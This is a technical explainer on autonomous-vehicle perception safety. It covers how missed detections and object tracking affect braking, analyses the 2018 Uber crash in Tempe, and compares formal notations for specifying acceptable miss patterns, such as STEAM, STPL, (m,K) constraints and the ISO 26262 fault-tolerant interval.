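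In that analysis, however, the best single predictor was a sum of time: the share of time the driver's eyes were off the path between three seconds and one second before the crash (or, in a near crash, before the moment when the time to collision was shortest). It was a much stronger predictor than the longest glance. Only a combination of three measures did better, and the National Academies concluded that no single measure fully accounts for the risk. But this sum covers only two seconds, and which two seconds they are is known only afterwards. The result therefore supports adding up missed time near the danger more than adding it up over a whole approach.

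Other results on glances are mixed. *How Dangerous Is Looking Away From the Road?* compared 24 algorithms on recordings from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study and found that the duration of the current glance predicted crash risk better than the history of earlier glances. But *Evaluation and Validation of Distraction Detection Algorithms on Multiple Data Sources* found that algorithms were more likely to detect such events when they considered cumulative glances. NICHD's *Reaching for objects while driving may raise teen crash risk nearly sevenfold* reports, based on six-second videos, that each second a teenager's eyes were off the road raised crash risk by 28%.

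These findings are compatible if more time looking away raises the average risk, while which glance ends in a crash depends largely on timing. However, we can't assume the numbers hold for a detector, because drivers mostly choose when to look away and avoid doing so when the gap is already closing. A detector's misses depend on the weather, the light, the distance and the object's appearance, and nothing makes them less likely at dangerous moments.

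### Braking too gently all the way

An integral could also add up errors other than misses. A vehicle may detect the car in every frame but brake too little, for example because it underestimates its own speed. The required deceleration is proportional to the square of the speed, so a speed reading about 7% too low produces only 86% of the braking needed.

If that error lasts for the entire approach, the vehicle still overshoots by less than 2.5 cm, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculated, and with only half the required braking by less than 2 m. (Solving their equations for that case gives about 0.9 m. It is not a pleasant stop, since the vehicle finishes with full emergency braking from about 5 m/s.)

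We can compare this with a complete interruption by counting each second with half of the braking missing as half a missed second. The approach at 50% takes about 9.2 s, so it scores about 4.6 s. That is more than twice the score of the two-second interruption that causes a collision, yet the vehicle stops safely.

The reason is that a proportional error leaves the correction working. Suppose the vehicle applies a fraction f of the braking it needs. The required deceleration then rises as the remaining distance shrinks, but the braking it actually applies rises with it, and both grow in proportion to

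1 / (remaining distance)^(1 − f)

For f = 0.86, the vehicle brakes only about 10% harder each time the remaining distance halves. With one metre to go, it is braking at 1.9 m/s². For f = 0.5, it brakes 41% harder with each halving and reaches its maximum of 8 m/s² with about 0.9 m left, which is roughly why it overshoots.

In a complete interruption, f is zero. Even if the vehicle holds its speed, the required deceleration doubles each time the distance halves, but the vehicle applies no braking, however much is required, until the detector finds the car again. An integral that treats half the braking for two seconds as equal to no braking for one second does not capture this difference.

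The calculation for 50% also assumes that the vehicle misjudges how hard it needs to brake but can still brake at 8 m/s² at the end. Worn brakes or an icy road would lower that maximum, and recalculating could not restore the missing force.

### When a limit on the total is sound

The theorem is about interruptions in braking, which can last longer than the missed detections that cause them. In the highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, for example, the controller treated the reappearing vehicle as newly detected and did not resume braking immediately. If each gap in detection adds its own delay, many short gaps can be worse than a single long one.

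In a more extreme case, the vehicle never brakes at all. The detector again misses every fifth frame, beginning with the first one in which braking is due, but braking now takes 0.4 s to resume each time the car reappears. Each new miss arrives just as the vehicle would have started to brake, so it hits the car at 15 m/s after 16 missed frames. The total missed time is 1.6 s, which is under the limit of 1.97 s. Adding the delay to each gap before summing gives 8 s, about the time the vehicle spent without braking. A sound limit has to apply to that second figure, or to missed time from which the delays have already been deducted.

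The vehicle must also recalculate its braking after every missed detection and have the full braking force available. With the rigid plan, missing a third of a second at the start uses up the 5 m gap, so a limit of nearly two seconds would be far too long.

The limit holds only for the situation used to derive it. The derivation assumes that the detector has a chance to find the car before braking is due and that the car stays still. If a pedestrian steps out at a distance where the vehicle must brake fully at once, the permissible total missed time is zero. Czarnecki and Kuwajima applied the same approach to other cases, including a slower vehicle merging in front and a vehicle ahead that stops hard. They also found it useful to limit consecutive errors in these scenarios, including runs of errors that begin when the scenario does.

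The limit on interruptions also has to allow for braking errors that are harmless on their own. A vehicle that always brakes at 86% of the required rate stops safely, but it is moving faster over the last few metres. In the stopped-car model, this reduces the shortest interruption that leads to contact from 1.97 s to about 1.56 s, even if the vehicle still brakes at 8 m/s² afterwards. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore include the largest tolerated braking error when they derive the limit, and treat any larger error as a separate hazard.

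## How does object tracking change the effect of a miss?

A tracker keeps short gaps in detection from reaching the planner, but it can make long gaps longer. If the detector misses a car for a few frames, the tracker normally keeps reporting it, and the vehicle keeps braking. If the gap lasts until the tracker drops the car, the vehicle may not resume braking until several frames after the detector finds the car again.

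### How a track begins, continues and ends

A track is the tracker's record of one object, with an identity number, a position, a size and an estimated velocity. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes the cycle that many driving systems repeat for every frame. The tracker predicts where each object should be, matches new detections to these predictions, and corrects each matched track. A detection that matches no track starts a new one. If a track goes unmatched for a set number of frames, the tracker deletes it.

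Most trackers predict by assuming that the object keeps its velocity:

predicted position = last position + velocity × time since then

A Kalman filter, the usual method, weighs this prediction against the new measurement according to how uncertain each is. When the detector misses the object, there is no new measurement. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends carrying the track forward on the prediction alone and increasing its uncertainty, a practice engineers call coasting.

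A single detection may be false, so a new track starts as tentative, and the planner normally doesn't receive it until further detections confirm it. In the drone tracker from *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), a tentative track needs several matches in a row, and a single failed match deletes it. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms a track only after five matches and an age of at least 0.5 s. It deletes a confirmed track after 0.5 s without a match and a tentative one after 0.2 s. The documentation of Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* gives a default track lifetime of 1.0 s, and by default the software does not publish tentative tracks.

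*Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) called simply counting missed frames the most common rule for ending a track. Newer designs still use this rule, including the one in *Optimizing Cooperative Multi-Object Tracking using Graph Signal Processing* (2025), in which vehicles share what they detect. Some trackers add other criteria, such as the one in *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), which also deletes a track once its position becomes too uncertain.

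### Eight misses or nine

The tracker in the driving software that Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested drops an object after nine consecutive misses, so c = 9. A simplified version of this tracker would report a confirmed car in every frame until the ninth miss in a row. We assume for now that its predictions are exact.

If the detector repeatedly misses the car for eight frames and finds it in the ninth, the count of consecutive misses resets every ninth frame. The tracker therefore reports the car to the planner in every frame, although the detector misses it in 89% of them. If the detector instead misses the car in nine consecutive frames of a 50-frame approach and finds it in all the others, the planner loses the car, although the miss rate is only 18%.

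When the limit c is a count of frames, doubling the cycle rate also halves how long the tracker keeps an undetected object, unless someone changes c. Autoware avoids this by setting the limit in seconds.

In some trackers, one detection does not necessarily cancel out eight misses. Developers changed Autoware's tracker in August 2025 so that a track's existence probability decays with a half-life of 0.5 s, according to a copy of the change log held by CodeScene, a code-analysis service. Eight missed frames at 10 Hz would reduce that probability to about a third of its earlier value. Whether one detection then restores enough of it depends on the detector's confidence and on the thresholds, which a simple count of misses leaves out.

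### What the prediction assumes

For a parked car, exact predictions are a fair assumption, since an object with a velocity of zero stays where it is. They are much less reasonable for an object that changes its speed during the gap. If it accelerates or brakes at a constant rate a for t seconds, a constant-velocity prediction is wrong by

position error = ½ × a × t²

If the detector misses a car for eight frames at 10 Hz, 0.9 s passes between detections. If the car ahead starts braking at 6 m/s² just after the last detection before the gap, it is 2.4 m closer than predicted and 5.4 m/s slower by the next one. Both errors make the required deceleration look smaller than it is. A pedestrian who was standing at the kerb and sets off at 1.5 m/s covers 1.35 m in the same time, while the track stays at the kerb.

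A wrong prediction can also break the track. The tracker matches a detection to an existing track only if it lies near the predicted position, and Autoware's default limit for a car is 2 m. The braking car is 2.4 m from its predicted position, so its next detection would start a new track, even though eight misses were too few to delete the old one. Repeating eight misses and one detection is therefore harmless only if the object moves roughly as predicted.

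*Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (2026) describes a multi-camera system that addresses this drift by comparing the whole path of a new track with the projected paths of lost ones. The system can also use another camera's view to keep a track going.

Tracking is easier in recordings because software can use later observations to improve earlier estimates. *Foundation4D* (2026) does this and interpolates across gaps, then makes a second pass with a longer track lifetime to join the remaining fragments. A moving vehicle has to act before the later observations exist, so tracks reconstructed from recordings can look much more complete than the ones its planner would have received.

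### Why a miss can outlast itself

After deleting a track, the tracker has nothing to which it can attach the returning object. It starts a new, tentative track. If confirmation takes m detections in a row and the planner receives the object with the last of them, a run of n misses hides the object from the planner for

- 0 frames, if n is less than c
- n − c + m frames, if n is at least c

In a run of n misses, the tracker stops reporting the object at the c-th miss, so the object is missing from its output for the remaining n − c + 1 frames of the run. It stays missing for another m − 1 frames, until the tracker has accumulated m new detections. With c = 9 and m = 3, the tracker keeps reporting a car through eight misses, but a run of nine hides it for three frames, even though the detector has found the car again in the last two.

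Under the highway tracker's rule, a car that is detected again after its track has been deleted stays out of the output for at least half a second. A vehicle relying on that tracker at 100 km/h would travel 14 m in half a second.

A tracker may never confirm an object if detections keep dropping out. Suppose the detector repeatedly finds an object in two frames and misses it in the next. A tracker that requires three matches in a row and deletes a tentative track at the first miss will never confirm the object, although the detector finds it in two-thirds of all frames. In *ModTrack* (2026), a miss subtracts one from the count of matches instead of resetting it. The count then runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and reaches a threshold of three in the fifth frame.

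The new track also lacks a velocity history. One detection gives a position but normally no speed, and two detections 0.1 s apart give only a very rough speed. If each position has a typical error of 0.2 m, the difference between them has an error of about 0.28 m. Dividing by 0.1 s gives a speed error of about 2.8 m/s, which is enough to make a standing pedestrian appear to be running. With half a second between the two positions, the error falls to about 0.6 m/s. The controller may then add its own delay, as in the highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*.

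### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber Advanced Technologies Group test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s), with an operator behind the wheel. According to NTSB accident report HAR-19/03, the radar first detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away. The software then tracked her until the crash, so this was not a miss in the usual sense.

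The software kept losing track of her motion. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal based on its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever an object's class changed, the software disregarded its earlier positions. It gave objects classified as "other" no goal and treated them as standing still.

The last column of the table shows the deceleration needed to stop before the point of impact, estimated from the speeds and distances in the NTSB report.

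| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 s | Other | Standing still | 2.0 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still | about 4 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the vehicle's lane | about 7 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the vehicle's path | 8 to 9 m/s² |

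Between 3.8 and 2.7 s before impact, the software switched her classification several more times between "vehicle" and "other". Two positions a second apart would have shown that she was moving sideways across the lanes, but the software rarely kept her position history for that long.

At 1.2 s before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s² per second. The software then delayed braking for one second to verify the hazard and give the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in that case the system was designed only to sound an alert and slow the vehicle gradually. The vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph.

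The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and was looking down until about a second before impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its poor oversight of operators.

The one-second delay probably made less difference than the four seconds before it. Even if the software had started braking 1.2 s before impact, its own limits would have let the braking build up only slowly, and the impact speed would still have been roughly 30 to 36 mph. Fairly gentle braking starting 3.9 s before impact would have been enough to stop.

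Keeping the motion history might not have prevented the crash by itself. When the class stayed the same for long enough, the software used the history and still predicted that the woman was travelling along the next lane. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes. In a simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version classified her correctly 4.5 s before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 s before it. That version contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the history contributed.

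Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) list the Tempe crash among those that motivate their work in *Perception Simplex*. They argue that to avoid a collision, a vehicle only needs to know which space is occupied, not what the obstacle is, although they accept that knowing an obstacle's class helps with prediction. In Tempe, occupied space alone would have given a late warning, because the woman did not reach the vehicle's lane until about 1.5 s before impact. Her sideways speed would have given an earlier warning, and it can also be measured without knowing her class.

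Part of this problem remains in current software. Autoware runs its pedestrian and bicycle models side by side, so a track survives a change between those two classes. But its default matching table does not let a vehicle's track continue with a detection classed as "unknown" or "bicycle", so the class changes in Tempe would still have started new tracks. Autoware also estimates the velocity of unknown objects but does not pass it on by default. Developers can change these settings.

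### What longer memory and stricter confirmation cost

Keeping tracks longer makes them less likely to be lost during a detection gap, but it also creates phantom objects, which the tracker reports although nothing is there. A car that turns off the road during a gap stays on the planner's list until its track expires. If the tracker keeps a track for one second without a detection, a vehicle braking for the phantom at 3 m/s² during that time would lose about 11 km/h unnecessarily, and the driver behind would have to react.

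Stricter confirmation keeps out more false detections. If one appears at a given spot in 1% of frames, independently each time, three in a row have a probability of one in a million. (The real benefit is smaller, because a reflection or an odd-looking sign can fool a detector in many consecutive frames.) But real objects then have to wait as well. If the detector finds an object in a share p of frames, again independently, the average wait for m detections in a row is

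(1 − pᵐ) / ((1 − p) × pᵐ) frames

| Share of frames in which the detector finds the object | Average wait for three in a row | Average wait for five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.7 frames | 6.9 frames |
| 70% | 6.4 frames | 16.5 frames |
| 50% | 14 frames | 62 frames |

Requiring more consecutive detections before the car reacts to an object adds the most delay for the objects that the detector misses most often. At ten frames a second, raising the requirement from three to five adds an average of a third of a second for an object that the detector finds easily, but almost five seconds for one that it finds only half the time, such as a pedestrian in poor light.

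Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, measured both sides of this trade-off for a backup braking system. Their software can brake for a newly detected object based only on its position, before it has a reliable velocity estimate. Usually the object must be in the danger zone for two consecutive scans, but an object that is very close and blocks enough of the path triggers braking immediately. After three scans, the software switches to rules based on motion, which trigger braking only after two or three urgent scans in a row.

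A simulation covered 200,000 encounters in which a small object, about the size of a pedestrian, crossed the path of a vehicle driving at 3 to 30 km/h. The vehicle's software braked unnecessarily in 1.12% of the harmless encounters, but gave no brake command in 24.2% of the collisions that earlier braking could have avoided. When the software had tracked a car ahead from the start, it failed to command braking in only 0.05% of such collisions.

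Confirmation explains only part of that difference, because a narrow object also didn't meet the urgency criteria until it was close. The remaining 75.8% also overstates the protection, because it counts commands, not avoided collisions. On average, a command came 0.35 s before the impact would have happened, and the simulated brakes took 0.2 s to start responding. Pan and colleagues accept this trade-off because they expect the main driving system to handle most crossing pedestrians first.

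After the crash, Uber removed its one-second delay. It reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. The result may not hold at higher speeds, because the vehicle has to react to objects farther away, which it detects less reliably.

A tracker can ease the trade-off by requiring less evidence to continue a track than to start one. *SimpleTrack* (2021) lets a low-confidence detection continue an existing track but not start a new one. With this rule, 86% fewer vehicle tracks and 70% fewer pedestrian tracks ended too early. The drone tracker from 2026 uses low-confidence detections in a similar way. This helps only if the detector produces at least a low-confidence detection, which it does not do for an object hidden behind a lorry.

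*Immortal Tracker* (2021) goes further and never deletes a track for lack of detections. With an earlier tracker, ending tracks too early had caused 99.9% of vehicle identity changes in Waymo's recordings. Those recordings do not show how often this happened when the automated vehicle needed to brake. Keeping every track indefinitely would give a planner many phantom objects. A tracker could instead stop reporting a lost object but keep predicting its position internally, as *SimpleTrack* also suggests. The automated vehicle would then not brake for a phantom, and the tracker would immediately recover the velocity history of an object that reappeared near its predicted position.

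## How is a limit on missed detections written down?

A company that supplies a detector and a manufacturer that builds it into a vehicle have to agree on which misses are acceptable. A usable limit describes sequences of misses precisely enough for a program to check a recording against it. "At most 2% of frames" doesn't specify when the misses occur, and "never for long" is too vague to test.

The terms come from STEAM, an error model that Czarnecki and Kuwajima built on ISO 21448. An error sequence is a series of errors over time, such as missing one car in frames 3, 4 and 9 of an approach. It is a hazardous error sequence if it comes from a weakness in a component and makes the vehicle behave hazardously. A hazardous error pattern describes a set of such sequences by the timing and size of their errors. A hazardous behaviour pattern describes a set of vehicle behaviours by how far and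 for how long the vehicle departs from its intended behaviour. One example is going without braking for a total of 1.97 s or more while approaching a stopped car.

The behaviour pattern depends on the brakes and the driving policy but not on the sensors or the detector, so it stays valid if the manufacturer replaces a camera with a lidar. An error pattern applies to the output of one particular component, since the detector's output may contain five misses when the tracker's contains none.

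Perception errors are also the easiest to define, because perception output can be compared with a ground truth, which prediction and planning lack. Czarnecki and Kuwajima would count ruling out a likely future, such as a turn that another vehicle could plausibly make, as a prediction error. They judge a plan by its quality or by how far it deviates from the desired policy.

### Three ways to count misses

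Number the frames of an approach from 1 to n, and record an error sequence as the set of frames in which the detector missed the car. The basic STEAM pattern is then

all sets of missed frames, out of frames 1 to n, with at least k and at most m members

For the approach to a stopped car from 15 m/s, n is 150 and k is 19, which is 1.97 s rounded down to whole frames. Setting m to 150 covers all sequences that might end in a collision, while setting k to 0 and m to 18 covers those that cannot. The upper bound, m, also lets an engineer divide the hazardous range into bands.

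Czarnecki and Kuwajima found two more forms useful when they modelled other manoeuvres:

- **Total:** k to m misses anywhere in the window of n frames.
- **Run:** k to m consecutive misses anywhere in the window.
- **Opening run:** k to m consecutive misses at the start of the scenario.

They do not assign each form to particular manoeuvres, but the mechanics suggest that the total suits braking for a stationary object, because every interruption reduces the margin left for the next one.

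A limit on consecutive misses suits manoeuvres in which a single detection undoes most of the effect of the misses before it. Suppose the vehicle from the 15 m/s example is waiting 5 m behind a stopped car. It accelerates at 1 m/s² whenever the detector misses the car and brakes at 8 m/s² whenever the detector finds it again. After 30 consecutive missed frames, the vehicle touches the car. An isolated missed frame moves it forward by only about half a centimetre, so nearly 900 of these would be needed to close the gap. A limit on the total number of misses would have to be 29 to be safe, and would therefore reject a detector for harmless isolated misses during a long wait at a traffic light.

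The run is not completely safe here either, because the vehicle does not reverse after creeping forward, so three separate runs of 20 frames would also bring it into contact with the car. The form fits better in steady following, where the vehicle can drop back between runs if it has time.

The opening run suits manoeuvres that begin suddenly, such as when a vehicle ahead brakes hard or another cuts in. If the vehicle has to brake fully from the first moment, an early miss raises the impact speed the most. In the earlier example with no slack, missing one frame at 15 m/s leads to an impact at 4.9 m/s, compared with 3.7 m/s if the same miss happens after the vehicle has slowed to half that speed.

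The tracker also cannot cover misses at the start, because it has no track to continue. In the case study by Salay and colleagues, the detector must miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames to cause a crash: nine for the tracker to lose the car and five more for the interruption itself. That count assumes that the tracker is already following the car. If the detector has not yet found the car when a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h needs to brake, their values for speed and braking imply a collision after only 12 missed frames. A separate limit on consecutive misses at the start covers this case.

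In all three forms, a miss either happens or does not. For errors that vary in size, Czarnecki and Kuwajima use an error signal, a curve of the relative error over time, and define the pattern by an upper limit on that curve. For example, a limit of 0.14 on missing braking force covers every approach in which the braking force is never more than 14% too low. They can also define one pattern over several inputs at once, such as frames in which both the camera and the lidar miss the same car. This is necessary for redundant sensors because a miss by either one alone may be harmless.

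### Pairing the misses with a scenario

Before STEAM, Salay and colleagues had written limits as hazardous misperception patterns. Each is a pair:

⟨scenario condition, misperception pattern⟩

The scenario condition selects drives in which a certain vehicle behaviour would cause a crash, and the misperception pattern selects the sequences of perception errors that would cause that behaviour. In the case study, the scenario condition is that a vehicle travelling at speed v has a stopped car v²/(2 × 2.01) + 4 metres ahead of it. The misperception pattern is at least 14 missed detections of that car, not necessarily consecutive.

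They build such patterns from conditions on single frames. For example, FN₂₀ means that the detector misses an object within 20 m in a given frame, and 30FN₂₀ is the set of all drives in which at least 30% of the frames meet that condition. Both numbers are only illustrative. Because the frame condition includes a distance, a limit written this way can exclude distant misses, which none of the three STEAM counts can do alone.

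A limit on the share of frames with a miss needs a more careful definition than a limit on their number. Under the paper's definition, a drive matches the pair if any part of it matches the misperception pattern. Taken literally, this allows a part to be a single frame. If that frame contains a miss within 20 m, then 100% of the frames in that part contain a miss, so every such miss would match 30FN₂₀. Fixing the length of the part removes this problem. The frame condition also doesn't require the misses to be of the same object, so it would count a missed cyclist on the left and a missed car on the right together.

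Whatever form the misperception pattern takes, misperception must have no chance of causing a crash in a drive that meets the scenario condition but does not contain the pattern. However, the pattern can occur without leading to a crash. For example, two separate groups of nine misses match the 14-miss pattern, but the tracker makes them harmless.

The pair has a practical advantage for software that changes often. The scenario condition does not mention the detector, so after retraining it, the developer only has to measure the miss rates again. (How those rates combine into the probability of a whole pattern is a separate problem.)

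*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* reuses the stopped-car scenario but simplifies the pattern. It counts any single miss within a marked region of the image as hazardous, although a crash in the scenario still requires 14 misses. A monitor can therefore check each frame, but the result does not show whether the vehicle is in danger.

### One sequence, different verdicts

Without its tracker, the vehicle of Salay and colleagues can crash if its detector misses five frames at the worst moment. In this example, that vehicle approaches a stopped car at 33 km/h, so it should start braking 25.2 m away. The detector misses the car in frames 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9 and detects it in all the others. The vehicle comes within 20 m of the car just before frame 7.

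| Hazardous if there are | In this sequence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 misses anywhere | 6 | Hazardous |
| At least 5 misses in a row | 3 | Harmless |
| At least 5 misses in a row from the start | 2 | Harmless |
| Misses within 20 m in at least 30% of frames | 2 of about 33 frames | Harmless |

The vehicle crashes, so only the total gives the correct result. After frame 9 it is travelling at 10.3 m/s with 16.4 m left, and stopping in that distance would take 3.2 m/s² of braking. Its maximum is 2.86 m/s², so it hits the car at 3.4 m/s.

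The isolated miss in frame 9 decides the outcome. If the detector had found the car in that frame, the vehicle would have stopped 11 cm short of it. The total would still have been five, so a limit on the total would have given a false alarm, and the other three forms would have been right.

With the same k, the total form of STEAM flags every sequence that the two run forms flag, and may flag more, because every opening run is also a run and every run of k misses adds k misses to the total. The two run forms are therefore useful only with a larger k of their own, as in the example of the waiting vehicle.

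Whether the sequence is judged harmless also depends on where in the software the limit is applied. If the nine-frame tracker is added back and accepts the car at its first detection, in frame 3, it bridges every later miss. The planner then lacks the car only in the first two frames, so the sequence has two misses at the tracker's output and is harmless when the limit is applied there.

### Temporal logic

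A temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "in the next frame". Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, designed one for perception, called Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). It can refer to individual objects, to times and frame numbers, and to the positions and overlap of boxes. One of their requirements is that each object in a frame must exist in the next two frames within one second. As a formula:

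□ ∀Id₁@x. ( ⊙ ∀Id₃. (Id₁ ≠ Id₃) ⇒ □ ( (τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) ⇒ ∃Id₂. (Id₁ = Id₂) ) )

The box □ means "always". The part ∀Id₁@x takes each object in a frame in turn and stores the moment as x. The part beginning with ⊙ is true if no object in the previous frame had the same identity number, which means Id₁ is new. If so, some object must have that number in every frame that comes at most one second (τ − x ≤ 1) and at most two frames (F − x ≤ 2) later.

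Unlike the English sentence, the formula applies only to new objects. If every object in a frame had to exist in the next two frames, the rule would apply again in those frames, and no object could ever leave the scene. In the sequence above, the car is new in frame 3, present in frame 4 and missing in frame 5, so the sequence violates the requirement.

The two misses before frame 3 do not affect that result. STPL formulas can compare a detector's output with the ground truth, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues mostly apply them to the output alone, which requires no labels. Such a check covers only objects that the detector has reported at least once, so a detector that never reports anything satisfies the requirement.

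Another of their formulas partly makes up for this by checking the previous frame. It requires any car driving towards the vehicle in the road area ahead to have been present, and farther away, in that frame, since a car cannot suddenly appear in the middle of the road. In a pair of lidar scans from the public nuScenes recordings, a car without any lidar points is unlabelled in one scan and labelled in the next, so the formula detects the omission one frame late.

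Formulas of this kind also depend on the identity numbers. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that the tracker numbers objects consistently, but in their own example it doesn't. They ran a detector on six frames from KITTI, and the result violated the requirement on new objects. In their published data, the first violation concerns pedestrian number 4, who is absent from the second frame. But a pedestrian in almost exactly the same place in that frame has the number 3, so the detector had not missed this person. A different pedestrian box had disappeared. It lay entirely inside the cyclist's box and may well have been a second detection of the cyclist.

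The logic can also find errors in ground truth. The same researchers used a formula about objects that vanish behind others to find inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of KITTI's 21 tracking recordings. Some counts of missed detections based on such labels are therefore likely to be wrong.

STPL can express all the counts above, though some only awkwardly. A maximum gap is easy to write as a rule that an object that disappears must return within a set number of frames. STPL has no counter, so a limit on the total number of misses needs a chain of the form "eventually a miss, and after it eventually another miss", repeated 19 times for the 15 m/s approach. STPL can also restrict any of these rules to objects within a certain distance and compare an object's position or size between frames.

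No efficient method is known for checking arbitrary STPL formulas, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted part of the language that a program can check in polynomial time. Their program works on complete recordings, and it checked the occlusion labels on a recording of 390 images in less than two seconds. *PerceMon* (2021) describes a tool that monitors related formulas while a simulated vehicle drives. One formula requires every object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30%, since larger jumps can make a tracker confuse one object with another.

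### Weakly-hard constraints

Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that if a requirement on classification is too strict, a developer could relax it to "at least 4 out of 5 frames". Engineers of real-time control software have long used rules of this type. A control task in such software has to deliver a result by a deadline in every cycle, and a hard real-time system must never miss one. Bernat, Burns and Llamosí (2001), in *Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems*, studied systems that may miss some deadlines, provided the misses follow a known rule. The most common rule, the (m, K) constraint, is

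at most m misses in any K consecutive cycles

The notation is easy to misread because papers define m differently. *SAW* (2020) and *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024) use m for the number of misses allowed, while *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, by Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, uses it for the number of deadlines the task must meet. "2 in 5" therefore permits two misses under the first definition and three under the second.

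When applied to detections, the constraint uses a window of K frames that slides along the whole drive, whereas the STEAM total covers a single approach. The constraint can therefore be checked without knowing when an approach begins. "At most 18 misses in any 150 frames" guarantees no collision in the 15 m/s approach, wherever it starts.

A shorter window controls how the misses are spread. "At most 1 in any 5" allows the earlier detector that harmlessly misses every fifth frame, which a limit on the total would reject. An (m, K) constraint also limits the longest gap to m frames, if m is smaller than K. Bernat and colleagues worked out exactly when one constraint is stricter than another, so a developer can tell whether a detector that meets one must also meet the other.

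*Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Weakly Hard Real-Time Control Systems* (2020) defines further variants for lost radio transmissions. One requires at least n successes in a row in any window of m transmissions, which no limit on misses expresses. For example, requiring three detections in a row within any ten frames excludes the detector described earlier, which misses every third frame and so never gets an object confirmed.

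Software can easily check these constraints because a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can recognise every permitted sequence. Xu and colleagues use an automaton with four states for the constraint "at most three misses in a row". Each miss moves the machine to the next state, each success returns it to the first, and a fourth miss in a row breaks the rule.

The automaton can also be used to prove stability. In a linear control system, each cycle multiplies the deviation from the target by one matrix if the result arrives in time and by another if it doesn't. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) uses the automaton to allow only permitted sequences of these matrices. It then considers their joint spectral radius, the largest long-run growth factor per cycle that any such sequence can produce. If this is below 1, deviations die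 out under every permitted sequence. The 2020 analysis of nonlinear systems gives stability results for cases in which the matrices are not enough.

A vehicle with a stable control system can still fail to stop in time. Xu and colleagues point out that a stable system can deviate dangerously before it settles, so they limit how far it may deviate from its ideal path over a fixed period. For the stopped car, the permitted deviation would be the 5 m gap. *SAW* presents a tool for a similar problem, checking whether a nonlinear system that starts in a safe state remains safe under every sequence that a given (m, K) constraint permits.

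Proofs about missed deadlines apply to missed detections only if the vehicle reacts the same way to both. According to Xu and colleagues, a system that misses a deadline commonly either repeats the last command or sets it to zero. A vehicle that was braking would then either continue to brake or roll freely. After a missed detection, the vehicle instead accelerates. A constraint that is safe for missed deadlines may therefore be too loose for missed detections.

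Constraints of this kind, including (m, K) constraints, do not depend on when in a manoeuvre the misses occur. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a missed deadline matters more during a critical manoeuvre than in steady driving. A developer would therefore need one constraint for ordinary driving, a tighter one for hard braking, and a rule for switching between them.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

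ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, uses a single duration. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism steps in. The time needed to notice the fault plus the time needed to react to it must fit within this interval:

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

This works well for a camera cable that comes loose, since the fault has a clear start and does not go away by itself. If the detector permanently loses the stopped car at the worst moment of the 15 m/s approach, the vehicle has 1.97 s before braking can no longer prevent contact. If the brakes need 0.5 s to respond, that leaves 1.47 s to notice the problem. The interval would be about 2.2 s if it ended at contact instead.

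A single interval is poorly suited to misses that come and go. If each detection counts as the end of the fault, the timer restarts with every detection, and the interval limits only the longest gap. The sequence above that ended in a crash would pass, because its longest gap lasted 0.3 s and the vehicle could tolerate almost 0.48 s. There is also no broken part for a diagnostic test to find. A missed car produces the same output as an empty road, so the problem may go unnoticed until the car is detected again.

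The table compares what each notation can express about the misses of one object.

| Notation | Total missed time | Longest gap | Timing within the manoeuvre | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEAM total | Yes | No | No | Separate pattern needed |
| STEAM run | No | Yes | No | Separate pattern needed |
| STEAM opening run | No | First gap only | Start only | Separate pattern needed |
| Scenario and misperception pair | Yes | Yes | Yes, for example by distance | Yes |
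| STPL | Yes, with long formulas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (m, K) constraint | If K covers the approach | Yes | No | No |
| Fault-tolerant time interval | No | Yes | No | No |

The pair can express everything in the table because Salay and colleagues deliberately don't prescribe a language for its two conditions. An engineer can write them in ordinary logic, in temporal logic or as a simple count. The drawback is that two companies that both use such pairs may still need to agree on a language before one can check the other's limits.

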